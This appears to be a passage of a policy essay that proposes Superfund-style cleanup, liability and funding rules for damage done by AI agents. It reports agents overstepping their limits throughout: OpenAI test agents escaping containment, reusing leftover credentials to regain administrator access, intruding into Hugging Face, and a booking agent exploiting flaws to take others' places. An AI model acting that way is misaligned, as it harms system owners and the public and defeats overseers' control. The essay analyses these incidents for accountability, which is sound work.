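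But if the gym simply put the stranger at the top of the next waiting list, everyone else on that list would move down because of what the agent did. The directive avoids this by requiring compensatory remediation to consist of additional improvements. For the stranger, that could mean an extra place if the room has space, or one of the man's own bookings. His agent had used another flaw to book him into classes months beyond the gym's normal limit, so he had places to give up. Otherwise he could pay the stranger $18 and something for the trouble. Since the loss fell on a person, the gym could also ask the stranger which they preferred.

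### What "finished" could mean for an agent

An agent cleanup could follow the same two stages as a Superfund site, with quick emergency steps followed by a standard for completion.

| What remains | Emergency step | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Revoke every credential the agent held, created or could read | Owners have replaced them, removed any accounts or stored copies the agent left, and found no later use of the old ones |
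| Altered data | Mark the records as suspect | Each record holds the value it would have had without the agent, or its owner has accepted another value; known recipients have the correction |
| Copies held by others | Take down public copies and ask known holders not to use theirs | Each known holder has confirmed deletion in writing, or the company has set a date to check again |
| Misinformed people | Send a short warning | Each person has a specific correction, and the company has dealt with the losses of anyone who relied on the mistake |

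The test for credentials has to include stored copies because OpenAI's agents used leftover ones to regain administrator access.

For altered data, the directive's baseline is a better target than the value before the agent acted. If a customer has moved since then, restoring the old address would introduce a new error. Legislators could also borrow standards from other laws and rules, as they did in CERCLA. The GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate, and accounting rules require a company's books to match its bank statements.

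Copies held by others are the closest equivalent to buried waste, because nobody can be certain that a stranger has deleted a file. The company can search for the file periodically and keep warning the people it concerns. Five years between checks would be much too long for stolen data, so checking after three months and again after a year would make more sense.

Checking every record may be too expensive in a large cleanup. If someone checks a random sample of *n* restored records and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 1% for a sample of 300 and about 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. A regulator could set an acceptable range, as EPA does for cancer risk, and choose a limit within it based on how the records are used. An error rate of 1% could be acceptable for a list of newsletter subscribers, but staff should check every medication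 record.

The company whose agent caused the damage should not certify its own cleanup. Under the European Union's *Directive 2004/35/CE of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), the operator proposes the remedies and a public authority decides on them. Most agent incidents would not need a regulator, and the owner of each affected system could sign off on its own records. A regulator or an independent auditor would take over if the incident was large, if the parties disagreed, or if the owner had also run the agent. The billing company both owned the affected system and ran the agent, so its sign-off on its customers' records would be weak evidence that the cleanup was finished.

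A period for public objections, like the one EPA holds before it deletes a site from the Superfund list, would help people the inventory missed. The person who lost a place on the waiting list might be one of them, if they had questioned the loss.

### The billing agent's 164 leftovers

The billing company still has to deal with 30 conflicting edits, 6 lost refunds, 8 shipped orders and 120 misinformed customers. For each, it can restore the value, compensate someone, monitor the effect, or accept it as it is.

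Staff start with the 30 conflicts and work out what each record would contain if the agent had never run. In 22 cases, the later change was a reaction to the agent's mistake, so they restore the right value. The customer whose discount an employee had settled at 10%, for example, gets the original 15% back. In the other eight cases, the later change would have happened anyway, such as when a customer had moved, so staff keep the new value.

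The company also accepts the loss of the six refunds, since the money was its own. Accepting a loss is reasonable if it falls on the party responsible or if the person affected agrees to it. The company could not accept the loss from the eight shipped orders on its supplier's behalf, so it pays for the goods or their return.

The company sends corrections to all 120 customers. Nine reply that they had already acted on the wrong email, for example by paying the wrong amount, and the company covers their losses. The other 111 have not reported any harm, but some may not have read the correction, so staff watch their accounts for three months.

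| Leftover | Restored | Compensated | Monitored | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 conflicting edits | 22 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 lost refunds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 shipped orders | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 misinformed customers | 0 | 9 | 111 | 0 |
| All 164 | 22 | 17 | 111 | 14 |

With the earlier 436, the company has now restored 458 of the 600 changes, about 76%. It can't reach 100%, so a rule that demanded complete restoration would keep the cleanup open forever. A better rule would require an outcome and a reason for every change in the inventory, and would treat the cleanup as finished when monitoring ends without new problems.

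An interim loss can remain after a record is restored. If the company sent the customer with the 15% discount an invoice for goods worth $400 while the agent's 5% was in place, the customer paid $40 too much, and correcting the discount doesn't return that money. The company therefore has to check how it used all 400 edited records before the agent's changes were reversed, including the 370 that the program handled automatically.

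### Whether the agent may run again

Alex Sobel's proposed clause would keep a British data centre shut until its operator had completed a post-mortem. A law on agents could go further and keep an agent switched off until someone had certified the cleanup.

The main argument for this is that a company that needs its agent back will finish the repairs much sooner than one that is only waiting for a fine. Restarting early can also repeat the damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after it resumed its evaluations. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent, Kiro, that took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours in December 2025. It was at least the second such disruption in a few months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. A restarted agent can also make new changes on top of the old ones, which makes the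 inventory harder to use.

On the other hand, full certification can take a long time and may depend on trivial matters. If the billing agent saves the company $2,000 a day, keeping it off for three months while staff monitor 111 accounts would cost about $180,000. A supplier could delay its signature to get a better settlement. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide incidents or leave awkward changes out of the inventory. And if the restriction covered the underlying model, thousands of customers unconnected to the incident would lose service. Wang and colleagues found that the same model can fail differently depending on how a company sets it up, so a restart rule should apply to the set-up that failed, including its permissions and tools.

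Since 1996, CERCLA has allowed the federal government to transfer contaminated land before the cleanup is complete, provided that someone guarantees to make it fit for its intended use. An agent could similarly restart before its cleanup is complete, once the emergency steps are done, the company has found and fixed the cause, the people affected have been notified, and an approved, funded plan covers the remaining work.

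The restart could also come in stages, like the cleanup of a large site. The billing agent might begin by drafting emails for a person to send. It could edit customer records again once staff had settled the 400 edits. A person would approve each refund and supplier order until the three months of monitoring were over. If the company fell behind on its repairs, it would lose permission to run the agent until it caught up.

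## Who has to do the cleanup

The billing company repaired its agent's changes, and nobody disputed that it should, because it had put the agent to work and owned most of the records. It is harder to decide who should clean up when one company builds the model, another deploys the agent, a third rents out the computers and a fourth suffers the damage. Congress faced a similar problem with waste dumps in 1980, and made nearly everyone connected with a site liable for its cleanup.

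### Liability under CERCLA section 107

Under Section 107 of CERCLA, liability falls on a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or operated it at the time of the dumping, parties that produced the waste or arranged for its disposal, and transporters that chose the site. Liability is strict, so following industry standards is no defence, according to EPA. It is also retroactive, so a company can owe money for dumping that was legal at the time.

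These parties must pay the government's cleanup costs, damages for lost natural resources and the cost of certain health studies. CERCLA does not cover neighbours' illnesses or the lost value of their homes, so neighbours have to sue for those losses under state law.

A defendant can avoid liability by proving that the sole cause of the release was an act of God, an act of war, or a third party with whom it had no contract. In *Tomorrow's News Today*, a review of the case law, the Superfund litigator Thomas writes that no court has ever found an act of God to be the sole cause of contamination, and that no major decision has accepted the act-of-war defence. He calls the original third-party defence largely worthless, because an owner could be liable for pollution it had neither caused nor known about.

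If a site may present an imminent and substantial danger, section 106 lets EPA order a party to clean it up. EPA can also do the work itself and sue for the cost afterwards. A party generally can't challenge a cleanup order in court until EPA tries to enforce it or recover money. A party that refuses to comply without good cause risks daily fines and damages of up to three times what EPA spends as a result. One that complies and later proves it was not liable can claim its costs from the Superfund trust fund.

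Either way, the cleanup comes before the dispute over who pays. Cleaning up first would make even more sense for AI agents, because wrong records spread to other systems much faster than most chemicals spread through soil.

Because liability is usually joint and several, the government can collect the whole cost from one company. Courts have held that it does not have to find every other available defendant first. A party that pays more than its share can sue the others for contribution, a right Congress wrote into the statute in 1986. The judge divides the cost using whatever fairness factors he or she considers appropriate, such as how much waste each party sent, how toxic it was and how well each party cooperated. A party that has settled with the government is protected from contribution claims over the matters it settled, which is a good reason to settle early.

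The contribution rules had a serious gap for companies that cleaned up before anyone sued them. Aviall, an aviation company, cleaned up contaminated sites it had bought in Texas and sued the previous owner for a share of the cost. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that Aviall could not seek contribution under the 1986 provision because nobody had sued it first. According to Thomas, the ruling left many companies that had cleaned up voluntarily with no CERCLA claim. In 2007 the Court ruled that such companies could recover their costs directly under section 107. Hugging Face also started its repairs without waiting for a lawsuit. A law on agents should make clear from the start that an owner who repairs promptly can recover the cost.

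### How a court divides the bill

Joint and several liability applies only if the harm can't be divided, and the leading case on dividing it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant distributed farm chemicals from a site in Arvin, California. It owned 3.8 acres and, for part of its time there, leased 0.9 acres next door from two railway companies, according to Evans's comment on the ruling. Chemicals spilled and leaked on both pieces of land. EPA and a state agency spent millions protecting the drinking water and then, with Brown & Bryant out of business, sued the railways as landowners and Shell as a supplier of some of the chemicals.

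The trial judge estimated the railways' share from three fractions:

- The leased land was 0.9 of the 4.7 acres, or 19% of the area.
- B&B leased it for 13 of the 29 years it operated, or 45% of the time.
- Only two of the three chemicals that needed cleaning up had come from the leased land in significant quantities, and those two made up about two thirds of the contamination.

Multiplying them gives

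0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.056, or about 6%

The judge increased the estimate by 50% to allow for error, which brought the railways' share to 9%. An appeals court rejected the estimate and held the railways liable for everything, but the Supreme Court restored the 9% share by eight votes to one. A defendant has to show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, but a rough one can be enough.

The calculation assumes that B&B spilled chemicals evenly across the site and throughout the 29 years. Mugdan (2010) criticised the equation in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* while he was a senior Superfund official at EPA. Applying the same multiplication to B&B's own land, which was 81% of the area and in use 100% of the time with all three chemicals, gives 81%. Adding the railways' 6% makes 87%, which leaves 13% of the contamination unassigned. The 81% is too low because B&B's land was the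 whole site in the years before the lease. On the judge's assumptions, the railways' 6% is right and B&B's share is the remaining 94%.

The 9% also has some independent support. The judge found that activities on B&B's land had released at least ten times as much contamination as activities on the leased land, which puts the leased land's share at no more than one eleventh, or about 9%.

Evans expected the ruling to make it harder for those who clean up sites to recover their costs. At Arvin, the railways' bill fell from the whole cost to less than a tenth, and B&B was insolvent and couldn't pay the rest.

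An action inventory would give a court much better evidence for dividing harm than acreage. Suppose the supplier from the billing example finds 80 wrong orders in its system, 20 placed by the billing company's agent and 60 by another customer's agent. If correcting each order costs $100, the supplier can collect $2,000 from the billing company and $6,000 from the other customer. Harm is much harder to divide when two causes combine in one change. If the model misread a price list and the deployer had switched off the check that would have caught the mistake, both failures were necessary for every wrong order, so counting orders would not divide the harm between them. In that case, joint and several liability, with a contribution claim afterwards, makes more sense.

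### The limit on "arranging" disposal

The Supreme Court also held that Shell had not "arranged for" disposal of the chemicals. Shell knew that some of its product spilled during deliveries to B&B, but this knowledge was not enough to show that it had planned for disposal, particularly when the spills were a side effect of selling a new and useful product (Faegre Baker Daniels, *Supreme Court Decides Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States*). Shell had also encouraged its distributors to reduce spills. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she thought Shell had controlled the deliveries closely enough to be liable.

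Most AI developers are in Shell's position. They sell a useful product, know that some customers' agents will make harmful changes, and try to reduce their number. If legislators copied CERCLA's wording and held liable anyone who "arranged for" an agent's residual effects, a developer could probably rely on this ruling to avoid liability, so a law meant to cover developers would have to name them.

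### Finding the equivalent parties for an AI agent

| Party | Closest CERCLA position | Duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, which puts the agent to work | Operator at the time of disposal | Lead the cleanup and pay for it first |
| Developer, which builds the model or system | Supplier, like Shell, unless it runs the agent itself | Hand over records; share the cost if the system malfunctioned; lead the cleanup of agents it runs |
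| User, who gives the agent a task | Someone who arranged disposal | Pay if they asked for the harmful action or ignored a warning |
| Host, which rents out the computing | Landowner, like the railways | Preserve logs and cut off the agent when notified |
| Provider of a tool or account | Transporter, if it chose where the action went | Help reverse transactions; share the cost if its own flaw made the harm possible |
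| Owner of the affected system | Present owner of a polluted site | Preserve evidence and take reasonable steps to limit the damage |

The last row shows why copying CERCLA directly would be a bad idea. Hugging Face and the moderator of DseWiki would both be liable as the present owners of contaminated property. Congress included present owners because they control the land and may profit when the government cleans it. Hugging Face made no such profit from having its servers rebuilt.

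Whether hosts should pay is harder to decide. The railways were liable because they owned the land, and by the same logic a cloud company would have to pay for whatever its customers' agents did, even though it usually can't see what they are doing. But a host can cut off an agent and keep its logs, and it would be fair to charge the host for damage that continued after it ignored a warning.

One party can hold several of these positions. In July OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so no one else could share the cost. Responsibility is harder to assign for the lost place on the gym's waiting list. One man gave the agent its task, other people had built the agent software and the model, and the booking company had left out the identity check. A court might divide the blame among them, but the stranger who lost the place needed someone to contact the gym before the class began.

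### The single accountable party in recall and breach law

Recall law avoids that delay by putting the manufacturer in charge. If a supplier's faulty part makes a car unsafe, the carmaker still has to run the recall. When Takata's airbag inflators began to explode, the carmakers that had installed them notified owners and arranged replacements, so drivers did not need to know who had made the inflators. The carmakers dealt with Takata separately.

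Under the EU's product safety rules, a company takes on the manufacturer's duties if it sells a product under its own name or substantially modifies it in a way that affects safety. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. This approach would work well for a deployer that gives a general-purpose agent new tools and broad permissions, since the developer may never have tested the combination.

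The GDPR likewise makes one party, the data controller, responsible for giving notice of a breach, and the processor must report breaches to the controller. For compensation, however, if a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the controller's instructions.

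This combination is a better model for agents than CERCLA's broad liability. One party would start the cleanup, and the others would owe it records and, where they contributed to the harm, money. The deployer is the best first choice because it chose the task and the permissions, and usually has a relationship with the people affected. If nobody can identify the deployer, the duty could pass to the developer, which may be able to trace the account. A small deployer might lack the skill to run a complicated cleanup, but it could hire someone and claim the cost from a developer whose model had malfunctioned.

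### Strict liability or negligence

Lawyers disagree about whether companies should pay for an agent's harm however careful they were, or only when they failed to take reasonable care.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reforms, arguing that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. Product liability might apply too, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Product liability would also miss harm from stolen models, many open releases, and models used internally, such as OpenAI's main research model in July, which the company never offered to customers.

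His other main argument concerns benefits that a developer can't charge for. Suppose a model will bring society benefits worth $100 million, of which the developer earns $20 million, and will cause $30 million of harm to outsiders even if everyone is careful. The net benefit to society is $70 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it probably wouldn't release it. Under negligence, it could release the model and owe nothing if it took reasonable care. The obvious objection is that the outsiders who bear the $30 million may get none of the benefits.

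Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has gaps. One that matters a great deal for cleanup is that the law rarely creates a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. If a careless developer's sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, existing doctrine may leave the customer with no claim against anyone. He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem", and most of the billing agent's mistakes would raise it too. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. That duty would help the defrauded customer and Hugging Face, but probably not a customer whose discount changed by mistake. For such cases, he suggests that courts could protect people's clear expectations of how safely a model will behave.

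The second gap is proof, since a victim may struggle to show what a developer did wrong inside its laboratory. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without expert evidence about the developer's methods. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that liability can't replace regulation before release.

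Porcaro (2026), a law professor at Duke, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts or state legislatures should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. American law makes people who do these things strictly liable because a serious risk remains even when they are careful. Porcaro argues that models that can break into computers also pose such a risk, since their guardrails will always be imperfect. Under his approach, the host and the user of a model could be jointly and severally liable, and judges and juries would not have to study cutting-edge research to define reasonable care.

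He admits that courts have traditionally reserved this category for risks of physical harm. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

The OpenAI case is a better example for negligence than for strict liability, though Porcaro calls it a perfect one. A victim would have plenty of evidence of carelessness in the warnings OpenAI missed and its hasty restart of the tests. Strict liability makes the most difference when a company has taken reasonable care and its agent still damages somebody's records.

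Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the novelty of AI and the need for new law are both exaggerated. He finds through economic analysis that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products, though their complexity and opacity call for some adjustments. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, for example, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have recovered with different treatment. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law normally holds manufacturers strictly liable for such defects, while claims about a product's design often depend on whether a safer alternative was reasonable.

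Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from those exposed to one without knowing it, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI. A deployer can read the terms, limit the permissions and buy insurance, but a supplier whose orders change overnight can't. This is a good reason to give affected third parties more protection than customers.

The dispute is mostly about damages, so a cleanup duty can be strict without settling it. Carmakers must fix defects free of charge even if nobody proves carelessness, and CERCLA imposes strict liability for cleanup costs but leaves injured neighbours' claims to other law. Legislators could likewise require a company to repair its agent's unauthorised changes regardless of fault, and leave lost profits and other consequences to negligence law. This would also weaken the objection about lost benefits. If repairs account for $5 million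 of the $30 million of expected harm in the example, the developer still earns $15 million and releases the model.

Besides the SAFE AI draft's liability clause, Congress also has the AI LEAD Act before it, a 2025 Senate bill that would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability principles. A new European product liability directive applies to software sold from 9 December 2026, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. It covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use professionally. A person could therefore have a claim if an agent deletes their family photographs, but the billing company's supplier could not.

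### The "AI did it" defence and the LASST suit

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) described the law as a simple guardrail that would hold up as the technology changes.

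AB 316 would stop the billing company from arguing in its defense that its agent acted independently, but it would not create a duty to repair the supplier's orders. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. The victim still needs a legal claim.

The first prominent test came on 29 September 2026, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law by knowingly causing the access. LASST cited AB 316 to block the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

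The word "knowingly" is still at issue. LASST alleges that employees or officers had "actual knowledge" or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI can point out that it did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 19 or 20 July, after the intrusion had ended. LASST will presumably point to what staff knew before the attack, including that the agents had escaped from earlier tests.

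LASST was not the victim, so it must also show that it was harmed itself. It argues that it had to divert staff and resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

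LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access and unsafe development practices. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. The injunction would help prevent further intrusions, but it would not require anyone to repair anything left over from an earlier one.

### Abatement: an existing route to a cleanup order

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a more powerful suit on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

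A public nuisance is something that unreasonably harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. Public officials can ask a judge to order whoever created the nuisance to abate (remove) it or pay for its removal, and they do not need a statute written for that particular hazard. Of the existing legal routes, this one comes closest to a cleanup order for AI agents.

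California courts have used public nuisance law to order cleanup on a large scale. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and other cities and counties joined. After a trial, a judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove lead paint hazards in houses. An appeals court upheld their liability in 2017 but limited the order to homes built before 1951. The three companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

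In the lead-paint case, the court distinguished an abatement fund, which pays to remove a continuing hazard, from damages, which reimburse people for past costs. Credentials, files and accounts that agents left on outside systems could count as a continuing hazard, and a judge could order OpenAI to find them, tell the owners and pay for their removal. Reimbursing Hugging Face for repairs it had already finished would be harder to justify as abatement.

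Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. OpenAI would have trouble using that reasoning, because the state's complaint is about agents that entered other people's computers during tests, not a product on sale.

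Bonta's office argues that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable", which answers the defence that AB 316 leaves open. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time the state sued.

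The complaint also covers an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening. OpenAI's monitors allegedly detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment, but the run continued for another two hours. If the state can prove this, it will have evidence of the continuing danger that an abatement order requires.

The state's complaint alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, in which the company credited its own monitoring and its responders' search of the agents' files for the discovery.

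The remedies the state has requested mainly aim to prevent future harm and impose penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists an injunction, abatement, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe up to $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of that size. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to each consumer. None of that money would automatically go to the owners of the affected systems.

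The suit could still help establish what happened. Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce more. If the court made a full list of the incidents public, it would help owners who do not yet know their systems were affected.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs may have the same problem, but that is a weak defence to a nuisance claim, since a factory can't excuse its smoke on the grounds that other factories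 pollute too. As of November, no court had ruled on either claim.

Florida is taking a similar legal approach to a different harm. Its June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, concerns ChatGPT's effects on users and includes counts of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also asked the court to abate the nuisance. In September the state cited the Hugging Face intrusion when it asked for a temporary injunction against developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, the National Law Review reported. A ruling on the strict liability count would be an early sign of whether courts agree with Porcaro or Calo.

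Abatement has practical limits as a general cleanup duty because it is slow, depends on an official choosing to sue, and requires harm to the public. The spam that the DseWiki moderator was clearing from one quiet website would probably not count as harm to the public.

### What CERCLA's wide net cost

The main complaint about CERCLA's liability rules is that too much of the money goes to lawyers. In 1992 Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation studied what insurers and very large industrial firms spent on Superfund and similar cleanups. They found that about 88% of the insurers' spending went on transaction costs, mostly coverage disputes with policyholders and the defence of policyholders against claims. For the industrial firms the share was about 21%. A 1993 RAND follow-up study of 18 Superfund sites put transaction costs at roughly a third of private spending, with a much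 higher share for smaller firms.

These figures come from the programme's early years, when many sites had produced lawsuits but little cleanup, so a high legal share was to be expected. The insurers' 88% is also a poor guide to spending overall, because industrial firms were paying for most of the cleanup. Even so, a small firm that spends more on lawyers than on cleanup has reason to object.

Contribution claims made this worse by pulling in people with almost no connection to the pollution. At a landfill near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, the companies that the government sued brought in others, who in turn brought in more, until hundreds of small businesses were involved, including a restaurant whose owner had thrown out ordinary rubbish.

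Congress responded in 2002 by exempting people who had sent only very small quantities of waste, generally less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solids, and many who had sent only household rubbish. A private party that sues an exempt contributor and loses must pay the contributor's legal costs. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had already given relief to lenders in 1996 and, in 1999, to people who had sent scrap metal and other materials for recycling. People in the scrap industry had been concerned that liability would discourage recycling.

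The other possible side effect was that developers would choose clean fields outside town over old factory sites, because buying a site could make them liable for everything under it. The economist Hilary Sigman tested this in a 2010 study of American cities, using differences between states' liability rules. She found that joint and several liability lowered industrial land prices and raised vacancy rates in central cities, but she found neither effect from strict liability. Buyers seem to have worried more about paying for other people's pollution than about paying for their own when they weren't at fault.

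The 2002 law also addressed this problem. A buyer can now knowingly acquire contaminated land without becoming liable for the cleanup if it first investigates the site's history and then takes reasonable steps to stop releases and limit exposure. The law also protects owners whose land was contaminated by pollution from neighbouring land, and funds grants for cleaning up abandoned industrial sites. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that a company that bought an old fertiliser plant in South Carolina had lost its protection as a buyer, partly because it had failed to clean out and fill some contaminated sumps.

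Some of this would recur with AI agents, since insurers and policyholders would certainly argue about whether a policy written for human mistakes covers an agent's. A retroactive duty would make those arguments much worse, because it would apply to policies priced before anyone had considered the risk. Legislators had a reason to make CERCLA retroactive, since the worst dumps already existed. But most of the harm from agents is still to come, so a duty that starts on a fixed date would still cover most of it.

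Chains of lawsuits should be shorter for agent incidents than for landfills. A large landfill may hold waste from hundreds of companies with poor records, while a typical agent incident involves a handful of parties, and an action inventory, if someone kept one, lists who did what. Lawmakers could shorten the chains further by setting default shares of the cleanup costs in advance. For example, the deployer could pay first and recover half from the developer if the model malfunctioned. The default would sometimes be unfair, but it would save both sides the cost of proving a more precise share. Individuals who gave an agent an ordinary request should be exempt, as people who sent household rubbish to a landfill are now.

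The equivalent of the abandoned factory would be a database or software project that agents had altered. A company taking over a failed competitor's customer records might refuse them if it also inherited the duty to repair every wrong entry. It could qualify for protection as a land buyer does, by checking the inventory before the purchase, correcting the errors it finds and passing on any notice to the people affected. Volunteers who maintain free software would need stronger protection, because they could walk away from a project that agents had filled with bad code and leave the problems to everyone who depends on it.

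## Paying when the responsible party cannot or will not

A court can order a company to pay for a cleanup, but it can't collect money the company doesn't have. At the farm-chemical site in Arvin, California, the distributor that had spilled most of the chemicals was out of business when EPA sued. OpenAI could easily afford the $4–15 million in computing that experts think it spent investigating its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. A ten-person start-up whose agents did the same thing might have closed.

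### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay what a court awards against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this also changes how a firm behaves before any accident. A firm can lose no more than its assets, so a firm with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

Suppose an AI developer can spend $1 million on better isolation for the machines where it tests its agents, and that this cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 4% to 1%. If the developer would have to pay for the harm in full, its expected saving is

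(0.04 − 0.01) × $100 million = $3 million

so it makes the improvement. A developer with only $10 million in assets would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the bill. Its expected saving is 0.03 × $10 million, or $0.3 million, so it keeps its $1 million and other people bear the extra risk. It would need at least

$1 million / 0.03 ≈ $33.3 million

at stake before the improvement paid for itself.

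The problem is less severe under negligence, as Shavell also showed. If courts would accept the improvement as reasonable care, a developer that makes it owes nothing even if the harm still happens. The improvement then removes the whole 4% risk of liability, so it pays for itself for a developer with $25 million in assets. The developer with $10 million still wouldn't make it.

Some precautions, such as rollback, reduce the size of a harm but not its probability. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, applied Shavell's approach to such precautions and found that the best policy can be to bar judgment-proof people from the activity. The small developer would save nothing by spending $1 million on protected backups that cut the harm from $100 million to $40 million, because it would be bankrupt either way. This is a good reason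 to require rollback directly rather than rely on the fear of lawsuits, though banning every small AI firm would go much too far.

Small firms also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. For the small AI developer, the share is nine-tenths. Full cover at a fair price would cost the developer $4 million a year, while its own expected loss without insurance would be $0.4 million.

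A rich company can put itself in the same position by moving its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell mentions this kind of shielding in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) as a complication for any rule based on a firm's assets.

### The Superfund trust fund

CERCLA's trust fund pays the "orphan share", the part of a cleanup's cost owed by parties who are bankrupt or missing. Taxes on industry originally supplied most of the money. The Congressional Research Service describes three of them: 9.7 cents a barrel on petroleum, between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton on most of the listed chemicals, and, from 1986, 0.12% of a company's income above $2 million.

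The fund also gives EPA leverage over companies that can pay but don't want to, because EPA can use it to do the work first and sue them afterward. The money EPA recovers goes back into the fund. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to do the work itself and keep control of the cost. Probst (2018), who had studied Superfund for more than 20 years, told a House subcommittee that EPA needs a sizeable reserve to make its threat to do the work and sue credible.

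In the 2025 financial year, companies' commitments to clean up sites or repay costs, plus EPA's bills for supervising them, came to about $982.9 million, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). EPA also keeps settlement money in special accounts, each reserved for one site. These accounts held about $3.7 billion at the end of that year, but more than half of the 1,343 sites on the priorities list had no such money available.

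Estimates of how often the fund has to pay vary. Guthrie, in *The Silent Strength of CERCLA*, uses a 2008 estimate that at about 30% of nonfederal sites, EPA can't find a responsible party or the party can't afford to help. Public Interest Network (2022), a campaigning organisation, reports that the programme pays for all or part of the cleanup at 45% of listed sites. That figure is higher partly because it includes sites where somebody else also pays. GAO warned in 2009 that limitations in EPA's data left the true extent unclear.

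Even a 30% orphan share is a lot for a law that makes nearly everyone connected with a site liable. An AI law that named only one or two responsible parties could leave a larger share. The share could also be smaller, because many of the companies behind old dumps had decades to disappear, while the agent incidents of 2026 came to light within months.

The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress revived none of them until 2021, relying on general revenue instead. Probst calculated that annual appropriations fell by 43% after inflation between 2000 and 2016, and that lack of money delayed the start of some cleanups in 14 of 17 years. According to Public Interest Network, EPA began 91 cleanup actions in 1999 and 14 in 2021. The lost taxes don't explain all of this, since Congress could have appropriated more and some of the newer sites were harder to clean up. GAO found that EPA was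 listing more mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up.

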